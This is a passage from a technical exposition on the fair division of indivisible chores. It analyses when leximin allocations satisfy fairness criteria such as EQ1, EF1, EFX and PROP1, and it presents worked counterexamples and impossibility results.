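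Their instance has the same structure as the one with P, Q and R. In a version with two agents, three chores and totals of 2,000, agent 1 has costs of 2, 2 and 1,996, and agent 2 has costs of 999.5, 999.5 and 1. The best allocation for the worst-off person gives the first two chores to agent 1 and the third to agent 2, for costs of 4 and 1. It fails EQ1 because agent 1 still bears 2 after losing a chore, which is more than agent 2's 1. To satisfy EQ1, agent 1 must give up at least one of the first two chores, and agent 2 then bears at least 999.5. This multiplies the highest cost by at least about 250 and the total by at least about 200.

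EQ1 harms the worst-off agent less in the instance with a hundred small chores. Moving one small chore from agent 2 to agent 1 satisfies EQ1, with costs of 101 for agent 1 and 99 for agent 2, and raises the highest cost by only 1, from 100 to 101. But agent 1's cost rises by 100 while agent 2's falls by only 1, so the total nearly doubles, from 101 to 200.

Neither allocation is attractive, partly because the model lets people exchange chores but not money. If the costs are sums of money, agent 1 could keep P, leave the hundred small chores to agent 2 and pay her 49.5, so that each bears a cost of 50.5.

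## When leximin limits envy: scaling and the number of agents

In the leximin allocation of P, Q and R, agent 2 bears 4 and agent 1 bears only 1, but agent 2 does not envy agent 1 because she would bear 17 with agent 1's bundle. Envy depends on what an agent would bear with another agent's bundle. Leximin does not take this into account, so nothing in its definition prevents envy.

How much envy leximin leaves depends on the scale of the costs and the number of agents. Without a common scale, there is no limit. With normalised costs, leximin satisfies EFX for two agents. With three or more, it can fail EF1, though it guarantees PROP1 for three or four agents but not for five or more.

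### The effect of scale

Suppose two agents must divide ten identical errands, each of which costs agent 1 one unit and agent 2 a thousand units. Leximin gives all ten to agent 1, at a total cost of 10, because even one errand would cost agent 2 1,000. Agent 1 envies agent 2, who does nothing, and would still envy her after dropping nine of the ten errands. Rescaling both agents' costs to the same total removes the envy, because leximin then gives each agent five errands.

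The difference in scale doesn't have to be large. If each errand costs agent 2 only 1.5 units, leximin gives six errands to agent 1 and four to agent 2, so that each bears a cost of 6. This fails EF1, because agent 1 would still have more errands than agent 2 after dropping one. When the errands cost agent 2 r times as much as they cost agent 1, agent 1 does roughly r times as many. An agent who inflates all her reported costs by the same factor can therefore reduce her share of the work, unless the group normalises the reports.

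The same thing happens with goods. Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, consider ten goods that are each worth 1 to one agent and a billion to the other. Maximising the smaller of the two agents' total values gives the first agent nine of the ten goods. Lin, Wu and Zhou (2025), in *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair*, show that milder differences also matter. When each good is worth either 1 or k to each agent, leximin guarantees only a fraction 1/k of what EFX requires, which approaches zero as k grows.

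Eckart and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a defect, which is reasonable if the numbers are points that people made up. A report of 1,000 then carries no more information than a report of 1, and five errands each is the obvious division. But if the costs are minutes, and agent 2 needs a thousand minutes for an errand that agent 1 can finish in one, the original allocation is sensible and agent 1's envy is a weak reason to change it.

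### Rules that use only the final costs

For goods, the maximum Nash welfare rule avoids the problem in the errand example. It picks the allocation with the largest product of the agents' values. If one agent multiplies all her values by a thousand, every product grows by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2019 that this rule always gives an allocation of goods that is EF1 and Pareto optimal.

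A welfarist rule scores each allocation by some function of the agents' final values and picks the one with the highest score. Yuen and Suksompong showed in 2023 that maximum Nash welfare is the only welfarist rule that guarantees EF1 for goods. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that, for any fixed k, no other welfarist rule guarantees even envy-freeness or proportionality up to k goods.

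Multiplying the agents' costs does not work for chores. The product is zero whenever somebody does nothing, so minimising it favours allocations that leave an agent idle. Maximising it can lead to waste. For P, Q and R, the largest product is 20 × 17 = 340, from the allocation that gives each agent the work she hates.

Eckart and colleagues prove that no other welfarist rule guarantees EF1 for chores either, even for two agents with additive costs. They define a welfarist rule as one that minimises a function C of the agents' costs, where C must rise whenever everyone's cost rises. However large k and β are, no such rule guarantees even the much weaker condition that, after an agent drops k chores, her cost is at most β times what the other bundle would cost her. Nor does any such rule guarantee the corresponding relaxation of proportionality for any β below 2. At β = 2 this relaxation holds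 trivially, because the bound equals the agent's cost for doing all the chores.

The proof begins with chores that people can split. For exact envy-freeness it needs four:

| | First chore | Each of the other three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 4 | 13 |

Agent 1 envies agent 2 unless agent 2 does at least half the work by agent 1's measure, which is two chores' worth. Doing that much gives agent 2 a burden of at least 1 + 4 = 5 by her own measure. Agent 2 envies agent 1 unless agent 1 does at least 6.5 by agent 2's measure, which takes more than one and a half chores. In every envy-free allocation, agent 1 therefore bears a burden of more than 1.5 and agent 2 a burden of at least 5.

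Suppose a welfarist rule always picks an envy-free allocation. It could have picked the allocation in which agent 2 does only the first chore, with costs of (3, 1), so its choice must score at least as well as (3, 1). But costs of (1, 3) are lower for both agents than those of any envy-free allocation, so (1, 3) must score strictly better than the rule's choice, and therefore better than (3, 1). If the two agents swap cost functions, then by the same reasoning (3, 1) must score strictly better than (1, 3), which is a contradiction. For larger β, the proof is the same with 2β + 2 chores and a higher cost for agent 2.

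To extend this to indivisible chores, Eckart and colleagues cut each chore into many small pieces and treat each piece as indivisible. If the rule leaves some envy in the divisible problem, they make the pieces so small that removing k of them does not end the envy. A rule that limited envy up to k chores would therefore also limit envy in the divisible problem, which is impossible.

The theorem covers leximin because a leximin allocation always minimises the highest cost, which is a function of the kind the theorem rules out. The example of the ten errands already shows the problem for leximin, and the theorem shows that replacing leximin with another function of the final costs would not help.

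Normalisation avoids the theorem because a rule that divides each agent's cost by her cost for all the chores does not depend only on the final costs. From here on, every agent has the same total cost for the full set of chores.

### Two agents

With two agents, normalised leximin satisfies EF1. One way to see this is through another result of Eckart and colleagues, on what they call normalised p-means. Let zᵢ = cᵢ(Aᵢ)/cᵢ(M) be the share of her total cost that agent i bears. The normalised p-mean of an allocation is

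((z₁ᵖ + … + zₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the p-mean is the ordinary average. As p grows, the largest share gets more weight, and in the limit it is the only one that counts. Eckart and colleagues prove that, for two agents and any p ≥ 2, every allocation with the lowest normalised p-mean is EF1 and Pareto optimal.

Leximin belongs to this family in the sense that, in any given instance, the allocations with the lowest normalised p-mean are exactly the leximin allocations once p is large enough. Suppose the sorted lists for A and B first differ at position r, where A has the lower entry. The earlier entries cancel when comparing the sums of p-th powers. From position r on, B's sum is at least sᵣ(B)ᵖ, while A's is at most n·sᵣ(A)ᵖ. Since sᵣ(B) is larger than sᵣ(A), sᵣ(B)ᵖ exceeds n·sᵣ(A)ᵖ once p is large enough. There are finitely many allocations, so some p is large enough for every pair.

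This value of p can be well above 2. For five people choosing between costs of (10, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (9, 8, 8, 8, 8), the sum of eighth powers is lower for the first list, at about 100 million against 110 million. The sum of ninth powers is lower for the second list, which leximin chooses, at about 924 million against 1 billion.

The theorem for two agents holds for every p ≥ 2, including whatever p a given instance requires, so leximin also satisfies EF1 in this case.

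The lower limit of 2 is also needed, because Eckart and colleagues show that for any p below 2, minimising the normalised p-mean can fail even PROP1. Their example for p = 1, where the rule minimises total cost, is similar to this one. Agent 1 has a cost of 10 for each of ten chores. Agent 2 has a cost of 11 for each of the first nine and 1 for the last, so each agent's costs sum to 100. The total is lowest when agent 1 does the first nine chores and agent 2 does the last, for costs of 90 and 1. Leximin gives each agent five chores, for costs of 50 and 45, which raises the total only from 91 to 95.

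### A direct proof

The two-agent result also follows from the definition of leximin. Scale each agent's costs to total 1, and suppose agent 1 envies agent 2. Let x and y be the costs to agents 1 and 2 of their own bundles, and let k be the number of chores in agent 1's bundle that cost her something. Since the two bundles together cost agent 1 a total of 1, her envy means that x is more than 1/2.

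First consider swapping the bundles, which would give agent 1 a cost of 1 − x and agent 2 a cost of 1 − y. The first is below x. If the second were below x as well, the swap would lower the highest cost, which leximin rules out. So 1 − y ≥ x, or

y ≤ 1 − x.

Next consider moving a single chore. By the transfer argument behind DEQX, each of agent 1's k costly chores must cost agent 2 at least x − y. All of them together cost agent 2 at most 1 − y, her cost for agent 1's whole bundle. Therefore

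k(x − y) ≤ 1 − y.

Rearranging gives kx ≤ 1 + (k − 1)y. Replacing y by its upper limit, 1 − x, gives

x ≤ k/(2k − 1).

An EF1 violation requires a larger x than that, so there is none. Agent 1's heaviest chore has a disutility of at least the average, x/k. If she still envied agent 2 after dropping it, x − x/k would have to exceed 1 − x, which means x > k/(2k − 1).

The inequality also limits an envious agent's share of the work. With two costly chores, she bears at most 2/3 of her total cost, and with ten she bears at most 10/19, or about 53%. With many chores, neither agent can bear much more than half of her total cost.

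Combining the two moves proves the stronger result that the allocation is EFX. Suppose agent 1 would still envy agent 2 after dropping some costly chore b. Move b from agent 1's bundle to agent 2's, then let agent 2 choose the new bundle she prefers. She bears at most 1/2. Agent 1 gets the other bundle, which costs her less than x in either case. Her old bundle without b costs less than x because b cost her something, and agent 2's old bundle with b added costs less than x because agent 1 envied agent 2 even without b. Both agents now bear less than x, so the first allocation was not leximin.

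This argument closely resembles the familiar method of dividing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. According to Eckart and colleagues, Plaut and Roughgarden proved the corresponding result for goods, that leximin with normalised values is EFX for two agents.

The proof also shows that when the costs are not normalised, only the agent with the smaller total can have an EFX complaint, as agent 1 does in the errand example. The proof needs only that x is more than half of each agent's total, so it still works if agent 2's total is smaller than agent 1's.

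An EFX allocation can give agents quite different costs. In the instance with chores S, T and U, leximin gives agent 1 a cost of 20 and agent 2 a cost of 9. Dropping S or T would leave agent 1 with a cost of 10, which is still more than agent 2's 9, so the allocation fails EQ1. But agent 1 would bear a cost of 11 if she did U instead, so she has no EFX complaint.

### How a third person changes the result

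With three agents, leximin can fail EF1 even when costs are normalised. Freeman and colleagues show this with the same four-chore instance in which it fails EQ1:

| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | Chores under leximin | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | c₁ | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 | c₂, c₃ | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | c₄ | 2 |

Agent 2 bears 4 and would bear only 1 with agent 1's bundle. Dropping either of her chores would leave her bearing 2, so she would still envy agent 1.

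The two-agent proof fails here because costs are normalised over all four chores. Agent 3 does c₄, which accounts for 11 of agent 2's 16 units of cost but only 5 of agent 1's. The three chores that agents 1 and 2 divide between them therefore have a total cost of 11 for agent 1 and 5 for agent 2. Their costs for these chores are no longer on a common scale, and agent 2, who has the smaller total, envies agent 1, just as in the case of two agents without normalisation.

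A third person can therefore bring back the errand example in full. Add one more chore, which agent 1 dreads and the other two hardly mind:

| | Each of ten errands | Extra chore | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 9,991 | 10,001 |
| Agent 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| Agent 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,001 |

Leximin gives all ten errands to agent 1, at a total cost of 10, because even one errand would cost any other agent at least 1,000. Agent 2 or agent 3 does the extra chore, at a cost of 1, and the other does nothing. Agent 1 would have to drop every errand to stop envying the idle agent. With more errands, the same construction shows that leximin can also fail EF2, EF3 or the equivalent guarantee for any other fixed number of removals.

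The extra chore makes the errands look easy for agent 1 because it takes up nearly all of her scale, leaving very little for each errand. She might object that an unpleasant task nobody asked her to do should not affect how many errands she runs. The others could reply that she was spared a chore she rates at 9,991. Envy-freeness supports her objection, because the idle person was spared that chore too. The others can point to proportionality, since she bears 10 and her proportional share is about 3,334.

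Agent 2 in the four-chore instance is in a similar position, since she bears only 4 and a third of her total is 5⅓. An envious agent always bears more than half of her total when there are two agents, but when there are three she can bear less than a third, because she may regard one of the other bundles as much worse than her own.

### PROP1 for three or four agents

Chen and Liu prove that every leximin allocation satisfies the weaker standard, PROP1, when there are three or four agents with normalised additive costs. They identify an agent who envies nobody, then show that a PROP1 violation would force her to envy somebody.

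We again scale each agent's total cost to 1. Suppose that agent i violates PROP1, meaning that her cost stays above 1/n whichever single chore she drops. Let x be the cost of her full bundle, and let k be the number of chores in it that have positive cost for her.

1. Some agent j envies nobody. Otherwise, start with any agent, go to someone she envies, then to someone that person envies, and so on. Eventually the path returns to an agent it has already visited. If everyone on that cycle took the bundle she envies, all of them would be better off and nobody else would be affected, which is impossible because a leximin allocation is Pareto optimal.

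2. Let y be agent j's cost. She thinks no bundle is better than her own, so her own costs her at most the average, and y ≤ 1/n. Agent i bears more than 1/n, so she and j are different people.

3. By the transfer argument, each of agent i's costly chores would cost agent j at least x − y. Agent i's bundle would therefore cost agent j at least k(x − y).

4. Each of the other n − 1 bundles, including her own, costs agent j at least y. Adding up all the bundles gives

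1 ≥ k(x − y) + (n − 1)y = kx + (n − 1 − k)y.

5. Agent i's heaviest chore costs her at least x/k. Since she bears more than 1/n without it, x − x/k > 1/n, which gives x > k/(n(k − 1)). This also requires k to be at least 2.

What remains is arithmetic, which is simpler if it treats small and large bundles separately. If k is at most n − 1, the last term in step 4 is not negative, so 1 ≥ kx. With step 5, this gives

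n > k²/(k − 1).

The right-hand side is at least 4 for every k ≥ 2, because k² − 4(k − 1) = (k − 2)² ≥ 0. So a violation needs at least five agents.

If k is n or more, the last term in step 4 is zero or negative, and it is lowest when y is at its maximum, 1/n. Substituting this value and the bound from step 5 gives 1 > 1 + 1/(n(k − 1)), which is false. So, for any n, PROP1 always holds for an agent with n or more costly chores.

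Chen and Liu arrange the last steps differently, showing that some third bundle would cost agent j less than her own, which contradicts the choice of j. Both versions use normalisation in comparing agent i's share with agent j's total.

Eckart and colleagues show that, with three or more agents, minimising the normalised p-mean can violate PROP1 whenever p is smaller than the number of agents. With three agents, for example, minimising the sum of squared shares (p = 2) can violate PROP1, whereas leximin always satisfies it.

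### Five or more agents

The limit of four is exact. Chen and Liu give this instance with five agents and seven chores:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 55 |
| Agent 2 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55 |
| Agent 3 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55 |
| Agent 4 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55 |
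| Agent 5 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 55 |

Agent 1 would bear 18 for a, b and c together, while any other agent would bear 18.1 for just one of them. Leximin therefore gives agent 1 all three, and each other agent gets the chore for which they bear 0.1. Agent 1's proportional share is 55/5 = 11, but she still bears 12 after dropping one chore, so PROP1 fails.

If agent 2 took over chore a and kept d, the allocation would satisfy PROP1 and still be Pareto optimal. Agent 1 would bear a cost of 12 and agent 2 a cost of 18.2. The highest cost would rise by only 0.2, but the total would rise by 12.1 because agent 2's cost for chore a is three times agent 1's. Eckart and colleagues credit Brânzei and Sandomirskiy with proving that an allocation with both properties exists for any number of agents with additive costs.

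Eckart and colleagues note that their results leave open whether, for a given number of agents, minimising a p-mean always gives PROP1 for some values of p at or above that number. This instance shows that no such p exists for five agents. If agent 1 kept only some of a, b and c, another agent would bear at least 18.1, and agent 1 would still bear the cost of the chores she kept. If she kept none, the others would bear at least 54.3 between them. In both cases, the sum of p-th powers would be higher than under leximin's allocation for every p of at least 1, so minimising a p-mean leaves all three chores with her.

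Indivisibility causes the failure. If people could split the chores, each could take one fifth of every chore and bear exactly one fifth of her total cost. The highest normalised cost under leximin would then be at most 1/5, so everyone would bear at most her proportional share. The same argument works for any number of agents.

The proof for three and four agents also bounds how far leximin can miss PROP1. When an envious agent has k ≤ n − 1 costly chores, her cost x is at most 1/k. After she drops her heaviest chore, her cost is at most (k − 1)/k², which never exceeds 1/4. In every other case PROP1 holds. So with normalised costs and four or more agents, nobody bears more than a quarter of her total cost for all chores after dropping her heaviest chore. For four agents this is PROP1 itself. For larger groups the guarantee is weak, because the proportional share 1/n keeps shrinking while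 the bound stays at 1/4.

An instance with 21 agents, two heavy chores and twenty light ones comes close to that limit. Agent 1 has a cost of 24 for each heavy chore and 2.6 for each light one. Every other agent has a cost of 49 for each heavy chore and 0.1 for each light one, so each agent's costs sum to 100. Leximin gives agent 1 both heavy chores, for a cost of 48, and gives each of the others one light chore. Agent 1's proportional share is 100/21, or about 4.8. Even after dropping one heavy chore, agent 1 would bear a cost of 24, about five times that share.

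Giving one heavy chore to another agent would halve agent 1's cost but raise the highest cost from 48 to about 49. Leximin rejects this change because its first priority is to minimize the highest cost. Agent 1 may find that hard to accept, because nineteen of the other agents do almost nothing in either allocation.

### Identical costs

The number of agents does not matter when they all have the same costs. Any given bundle is then equally costly to every agent, so envy-freeness and equitability coincide. Freeman and colleagues note that, in this case, an allocation satisfies EF, EFX or EF1 exactly when it satisfies EQ, EQX or EQ1, respectively.

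Leximin is EQX for identical additive costs, so it is also EFX. Identical costs have identical totals, so no normalisation is needed. Every allocation is Pareto optimal in this case, because all allocations have the same total cost and nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

Chen and Liu prove a more general result that does not need additive costs. It also covers mixtures of goods and chores, provided that everyone values every bundle in the same way. They define EFX by copying a chore instead of removing it. If c is the shared cost function, the condition is

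c(Aᵢ) ≤ c(Aₖ ∪ {x}) for every chore x in i's bundle.

If adding a chore to a bundle always increases its cost, a leximin allocation is both EFX and Pareto optimal. The proof again moves x from i to k. If the allocation is not EFX, k's new cost is below i's old cost, and i's cost falls because she has one chore fewer.

### Breaking ties by the number of chores

That last step fails when giving up a chore saves nothing. Suppose two agents have the same costs for three tasks. Shopping in town costs 4, visiting the library costs 3, and posting a letter as a separate trip costs 1. Doing both the shopping and the library visit costs 7. Posting the letter adds nothing to the shopping trip, which passes a postbox, but adds 0.5 to the library visit because it requires a small detour.

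| First agent | Second agent | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, letter | Library | 4 and 3 |
| Shopping | Library, letter | 4 and 3.5 |

Leximin picks the first allocation. This allocation is not EFX in Chen and Liu's sense, because even with a copy of the letter the second agent would bear only 3.5, less than the first agent's 4. Moving the letter would not lower the first agent's cost, so it would not improve the allocation under leximin.

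The remedy is to consider the number of chores as well as their disutility. Plaut and Roughgarden developed this idea for goods in a rule called leximin++. It maximises the smallest value any agent receives, then the number of goods that agent holds, and only then moves to the next agent. Hosseini and colleagues credit this rule with establishing that EFX allocations of goods exist whenever all agents have identical valuations, even non-additive ones. Chen and Liu cite a 2018 version for chores by Aleksandrov and build a rule for mixtures of goods and chores. Their rule ranks agents first by utility, then by how many goods they have, and then by how few chores they have.

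For chores alone, their rule minimises the worst-off agent's cost and then the number of chores she does, before taking the other agents into account. Giving up a chore now counts as an improvement for the worst-off agent even if it doesn't reduce her cost. The transfer argument therefore works again, and Chen and Liu prove that the resulting allocation is always EFX when agents have identical costs, whether or not those costs are additive.

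In the example, this rule picks the second allocation. The shopper's cost is still 4, but she has one task instead of two. Giving the other agent a copy of the shopping would raise that agent's cost well above 4, so the allocation is EFX.

This allocation is not Pareto optimal, because moving the letter back to the shopper would reduce the library visitor's burden by 0.5 and add nothing to the shopper's. No tie-breaking rule could avoid this. If one agent did both the shopping and the library visit, her burden would be 7, while the other agent's would be at most 3.5 even with a copy of the library visit added. That fails EFX too, so no allocation is both EFX and Pareto optimal. It is doubtful that EFX should be required here, since the shopper's only ground for complaint is a letter that takes her no effort.

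The conflict does not arise with identical additive costs, because a chore that adds nothing to one bundle adds nothing to any bundle. Tie-breaking then matters only under the stricter version of EFX that includes zero-cost chores. If two agents divide a chore that costs 5 and one that costs 0, plain leximin may give both to the same agent, which violates the stricter version. Breaking ties by the number of chores avoids this by giving each agent one chore.

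When people have different costs, no tie-breaking rule can guarantee EFX in general, because some additive instances have no EFX allocation (*EFX for Additive Chores*, 2026). A related approach does work when each chore costs each person either 0 or 1. *Revisiting EFX and fPO Allocations for Binary Chores* (2026) first minimises the total cost. Among the remaining allocations, it minimises the list of burdens sorted from highest to lowest, as leximin does, and breaks ties using the costs of people who have at least one chore that costs them nothing. It divides the burdens by weights, so some people can be responsible for more of the work than others. Every allocation it selects satisfies a weighted version of EFX, and no reallocation could improve on it, even one that split chores between people.

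## Fairness combinations that no rule can guarantee

Failing a fairness test counts against leximin only if some other allocation would have passed. In the four-chore instance where leximin fails EQ1 and EF1, the Pareto optimal allocation with costs of 5, 3 and 2 passes both tests. It is even EFX. Only agent 2 has more than one chore, and after dropping either c₁ or c₃ she bears a cost of at most 2, while agent 1's chore, c₂, would cost her 2.

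In other instances, no allocation satisfies all the required properties, so replacing leximin with another rule would not help. Some properties cannot always be satisfied together, even though each can always be satisfied on its own. EFX can be impossible to satisfy even by itself. Unless stated otherwise, costs are normalised, so differences in scale do not cause these failures.

### Equal burdens without waste

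Every instance has an EQX allocation and every instance has a Pareto optimal one, but sometimes no allocation is both. Freeman and colleagues show this with two agents and three chores:

| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 102 |
| Agent 2 | 97 | 4 | 1 | 102 |

There are only eight allocations to check. An allocation satisfies EQX when the figure in the fourth column is no higher than the lower of the two costs.

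| Agent 1 takes | Agent 2 takes | Costs to agents 1 and 2 | Higher cost without the lightest chore | EQX | PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | c₂, c₃ | 2 and 5 | 4 | No | Yes |
| c₁, c₂ | c₃ | 52 and 1 | 50 | No | Yes |
| c₁, c₃ | c₂ | 52 and 4 | 50 | No | No |
| c₂ | c₁, c₃ | 50 and 98 | 97 | No | No |
| c₃ | c₁, c₂ | 50 and 101 | 97 | No | No |
| c₂, c₃ | c₁ | 100 and 97 | 50 | Yes | No |
| All three | nothing | 102 and 0 | 100 | No | Yes |
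| nothing | All three | 0 and 102 | 101 | No | Yes |

The only EQX allocation gives the agents costs of 100 and 97. Swapping their bundles would reduce these costs to 2 and 5, and leximin picks the swapped allocation. It fails EQX because agent 2's cost is still 4 after dropping c₃, which is more than agent 1's cost of 2. Every other efficient allocation also fails EQX, by a much larger margin.

Leximin satisfies EQ1 here, since dropping c₂ would leave agent 2 with a cost of 1. With chores P, Q and R, it fails even EQ1. Every efficient rule also fails EQX in instances like these, but another efficient rule could always avoid leximin's EQ1 failures, because an allocation that is both EQ1 and Pareto optimal always exists.

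### Equal burdens and envy

EF1 and EQ1 can conflict as well. Freeman and colleagues give an instance with four agents and eight chores:

| | c₁ | Each of c₂ to c₈ | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 73 | 1 | 80 |

At least one of agents 3 and 4 does not do c₁, so her cost is at most 7. If agent 1 did two or more chores, her cost would still be at least 10 after dropping one, which would violate EQ1. So agent 1 does at most one chore, and so does agent 2. That leaves at least six chores for agents 3 and 4, so one of them does at least three, and her cost is still at least 2 after dropping one. But at least one of agents 1 and 2 does not do c₁, and the agent with three or more chores would have a cost of at most 1 from that agent's bundle, so EF1 fails.

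Freeman and colleagues state the result as a conflict among EQ1, EF1 and Pareto optimality. But the argument doesn't use Pareto optimality, so EQ1 and EF1 conflict even without it.

The two properties conflict because EQ1 compares the costs that agents actually bear, while EF1 compares bundles using one agent's costs. A single chore costs agent 1 more than seven light ones cost agent 3, but agent 3's comparison of bundles depends mostly on how many chores each agent has. Either property is easy to satisfy alone. Giving every agent two chores satisfies EF1. Giving one chore each to agents 1 and 2 and three each to agents 3 and 4 satisfies EQ1, provided that agent 1 or 2 does c₁.

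Leximin satisfies neither property. It gives c₁ to one of the first two agents and nothing to the other, and it divides the light chores four and three between agents 3 and 4. The agents' costs are 10, 0, 4 and 3. The agent with four chores would still have a cost of 3 after dropping one, while another agent has no chores. No rule can satisfy both properties here, but a different rule could satisfy either one alone.

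Hosseini and colleagues prove that EF1 and EQ1 can conflict for any number of agents from three upwards. For four or more they use the same pattern as above. Three agents need a different instance, because with only one agent who finds all chores equally costly, she can take the chore that the others dread, and nobody then envies her. Here is a version of their instance with whole numbers:

| | c₁ | Each of c₂ to c₈ | All eight |
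|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20 | 20 | 160 |
| Agent 2 | 139 | 3 | 160 |
| Agent 3 | 153 | 1 | 160 |

1. Agent 1 cannot do two or more chores. After dropping one she would still bear at least 20, while whichever of agents 2 and 3 avoids c₁ would have at most six light chores and bear at most 18. That violates EQ1.
2. Agent 1 has to do c₁. If she did nothing or a single light chore, at least seven chores would remain for the other two, and one of them would do at least four. After dropping her heaviest chore she would still have at least three, which cost her more than agent 1's bundle would. That violates EF1.
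3. Agents 2 and 3 are left with the seven light chores, and EF1 requires them to split these three and four. Agent 3 then bears at most 4. Agent 2 bears at least 6 after dropping one chore, which violates EQ1.

With two agents and normalised costs, Hosseini and colleagues show that an EF1 and EQ1 allocation always exists. They build one in which neither agent's bundle would cost the other agent less than it costs its owner. EQ1 then implies EF1. If agent 1 drops a chore x and her remaining cost is at most agent 2's, then

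c₁(A₁∖{x}) ≤ c₂(A₂) ≤ c₁(A₂),

and the outer terms give the EF1 condition.

Normalisation matters for this result. In the two-agent errand example, where agent 2's costs are a thousand times agent 1's, EF1 requires each agent to take five errands. Agent 2 would still bear a cost of 4,000 after dropping one errand, while agent 1 bears 5, so EQ1 fails.

### EFX and EQX together

The stronger properties, EFX and EQX, can conflict even for two agents with normalised costs. Hosseini and colleagues show this with three chores, where agent 1's costs are 0, 1 and 2, and agent 2's are 2, 1 and 0. They note that their proof needs the strict convention, under which EFX and EQX also apply when a zero-cost chore is removed. If only costly chores count, agent 1 can take the first chore and agent 2 the other two, for costs of 0 and 1, and both properties hold.

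The conflict does not depend on that convention. All costs are positive in Freeman and colleagues' two-agent instance, and its only EQX allocation gives agent 1 a cost of 100 when the other bundle would cost her 2. Dropping either of her chores would still leave her with a cost of 50, so EQX is incompatible even with EF1 in this instance. For goods, by contrast, Hosseini and colleagues prove that two agents with normalised values always have an allocation that is both EFX and EQX.

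All these conflicts need people to disagree about how bad a chore is, beyond some of them not minding it at all. With restricted additive costs, where a chore costs each agent either a common amount or zero, leximin satisfies EFX as well as EQX. If agent k does a chore that costs her something, it must cost agent i the same amount, because otherwise i could take it over for free and the allocation would not be Pareto optimal. So k's bundle would cost i at least as much as it costs k, and

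cᵢ(Aᵢ∖{x}) ≤ cₖ(Aₖ) ≤ cᵢ(Aₖ)

for every costly chore x in i's bundle. This covers binary costs, where every cost is 0 or 1. Neither the number of agents nor normalisation matters.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that binary costs still allow EFX and EQX together under the strict convention, but sometimes this is possible only with waste. Suppose that chore X costs 1 to both agents, Y costs 1 to agent 2 only, and Z costs 1 to agent 1 only. Efficiency requires agent 1 to do Y and agent 2 to do Z. Whoever also does X bears 1, even after dropping her free chore, while the other agent bears 0, which violates strict EQX. Giving X to agent 1 and both Y and Z to agent 2 satisfies strict EQX because each agent bears 1, but agent 2 then does Y, which agent 1 would have done for nothing. That seems a poor trade, and it supports leaving zero-cost chores out of the definition.

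### An instance with no EFX allocation

In 2020, Freeman and colleagues noted that nobody knew whether an EFX allocation of chores always exists. *EFX for Additive Chores* shows that, for every number of agents from four upwards, some instance with additive costs has no EFX allocation. Normalising costs does not change this, because rescaling one agent's costs does not affect whom she envies.

The four-agent instance has thirteen chores of three kinds:

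| | Each of 3 A chores | Each of 5 B chores | Each of 5 C chores | All thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 20 | 1 | 7 | 100 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 20 | 7 | 1 | 100 |

The proof assumes that an EFX allocation exists and derives a contradiction. Since all costs are positive, it is enough to consider each agent's cost after removing her least costly chore.

**Nobody does two or more A chores.** The four bundles cost each agent 100 in total, so at least one of them costs her 25 or less. An agent with two A chores and any other chore would still bear at least 40 after dropping her lightest chore, which is more than the cheapest bundle costs her. An agent with only two A chores bears 20 after dropping one, so each of the other three bundles must cost her at least 20. Those three cost her 60 in total, so each costs exactly 20. One of them is therefore the last A chore alone, and the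 other two contain all the B and C chores. But five of those chores cost her 7 each, and a bundle that costs 20 can contain at most two of them, so the two bundles cannot contain all five.

**The agent without an A chore has a bundle that costs everyone at least 20.** Three agents have one A chore each. By symmetry, suppose agent 1 has none. Suppose also that agent 1's bundle cost some other agent less than 20. That agent could have only an A chore, because with anything more she would still bear at least 20 after dropping her lightest chore and would envy agent 1. The other two A-holders could then have at most one extra chore each, or they would envy the agent whose single A chore costs 20. Agent 1 would be left with at least eight of the ten small chores, including at least three of each kind. She would bear at least 23 after dropping a B chore, so she would envy the agent with the single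 A chore. Agent 1's bundle therefore costs agents 2, 3 and 4 at least 20, and it costs agent 1 the same as agent 2.

**That bundle is too heavy for her.** Suppose agent 1 has x B chores and y C chores. Then

x + 7y ≥ 20 and 7x + y ≥ 20.

Neither number can exceed 5, so both must be at least 3. Agent 1 therefore bears at least 3 + 21 = 24, and at least 23 after dropping a B chore. At most two C chores remain for the other three agents, so one of them has none. That agent has an A chore and at most two B chores, from which agent 1 would bear at most 22. Agent 1 therefore envies that agent even after dropping a B chore, so the allocation is not EFX.

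Three people each do a large chore, so the fourth must do enough small chores to make up for not having one. Both kinds of people must find her bundle heavy enough, but any bundle that satisfies both is more than she can accept herself. With goods, one can start from all the items and keep removing any item whose removal leaves the bundle worth at least the required amount to somebody. This ends with a bundle that nobody finds much too valuable. With chores, everybody must find the bundle heavy enough, and people may disagree about which chore to remove next.

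The construction extends to any n ≥ 4. It has n − 1 large chores and s = 2⌈n/2⌉ + 1 chores of each of the two small kinds, with costs of 1, s + 2 and s(s + 3)/2. For example, five agents have eighteen chores with costs of 1, 9 and 35. The construction uses two kinds of agents and three kinds of chores. Neither number can be lower, because a leximin allocation is EFX if all agents have the same costs, and earlier work showed that an EFX allocation exists whenever there are only two kinds of chores.

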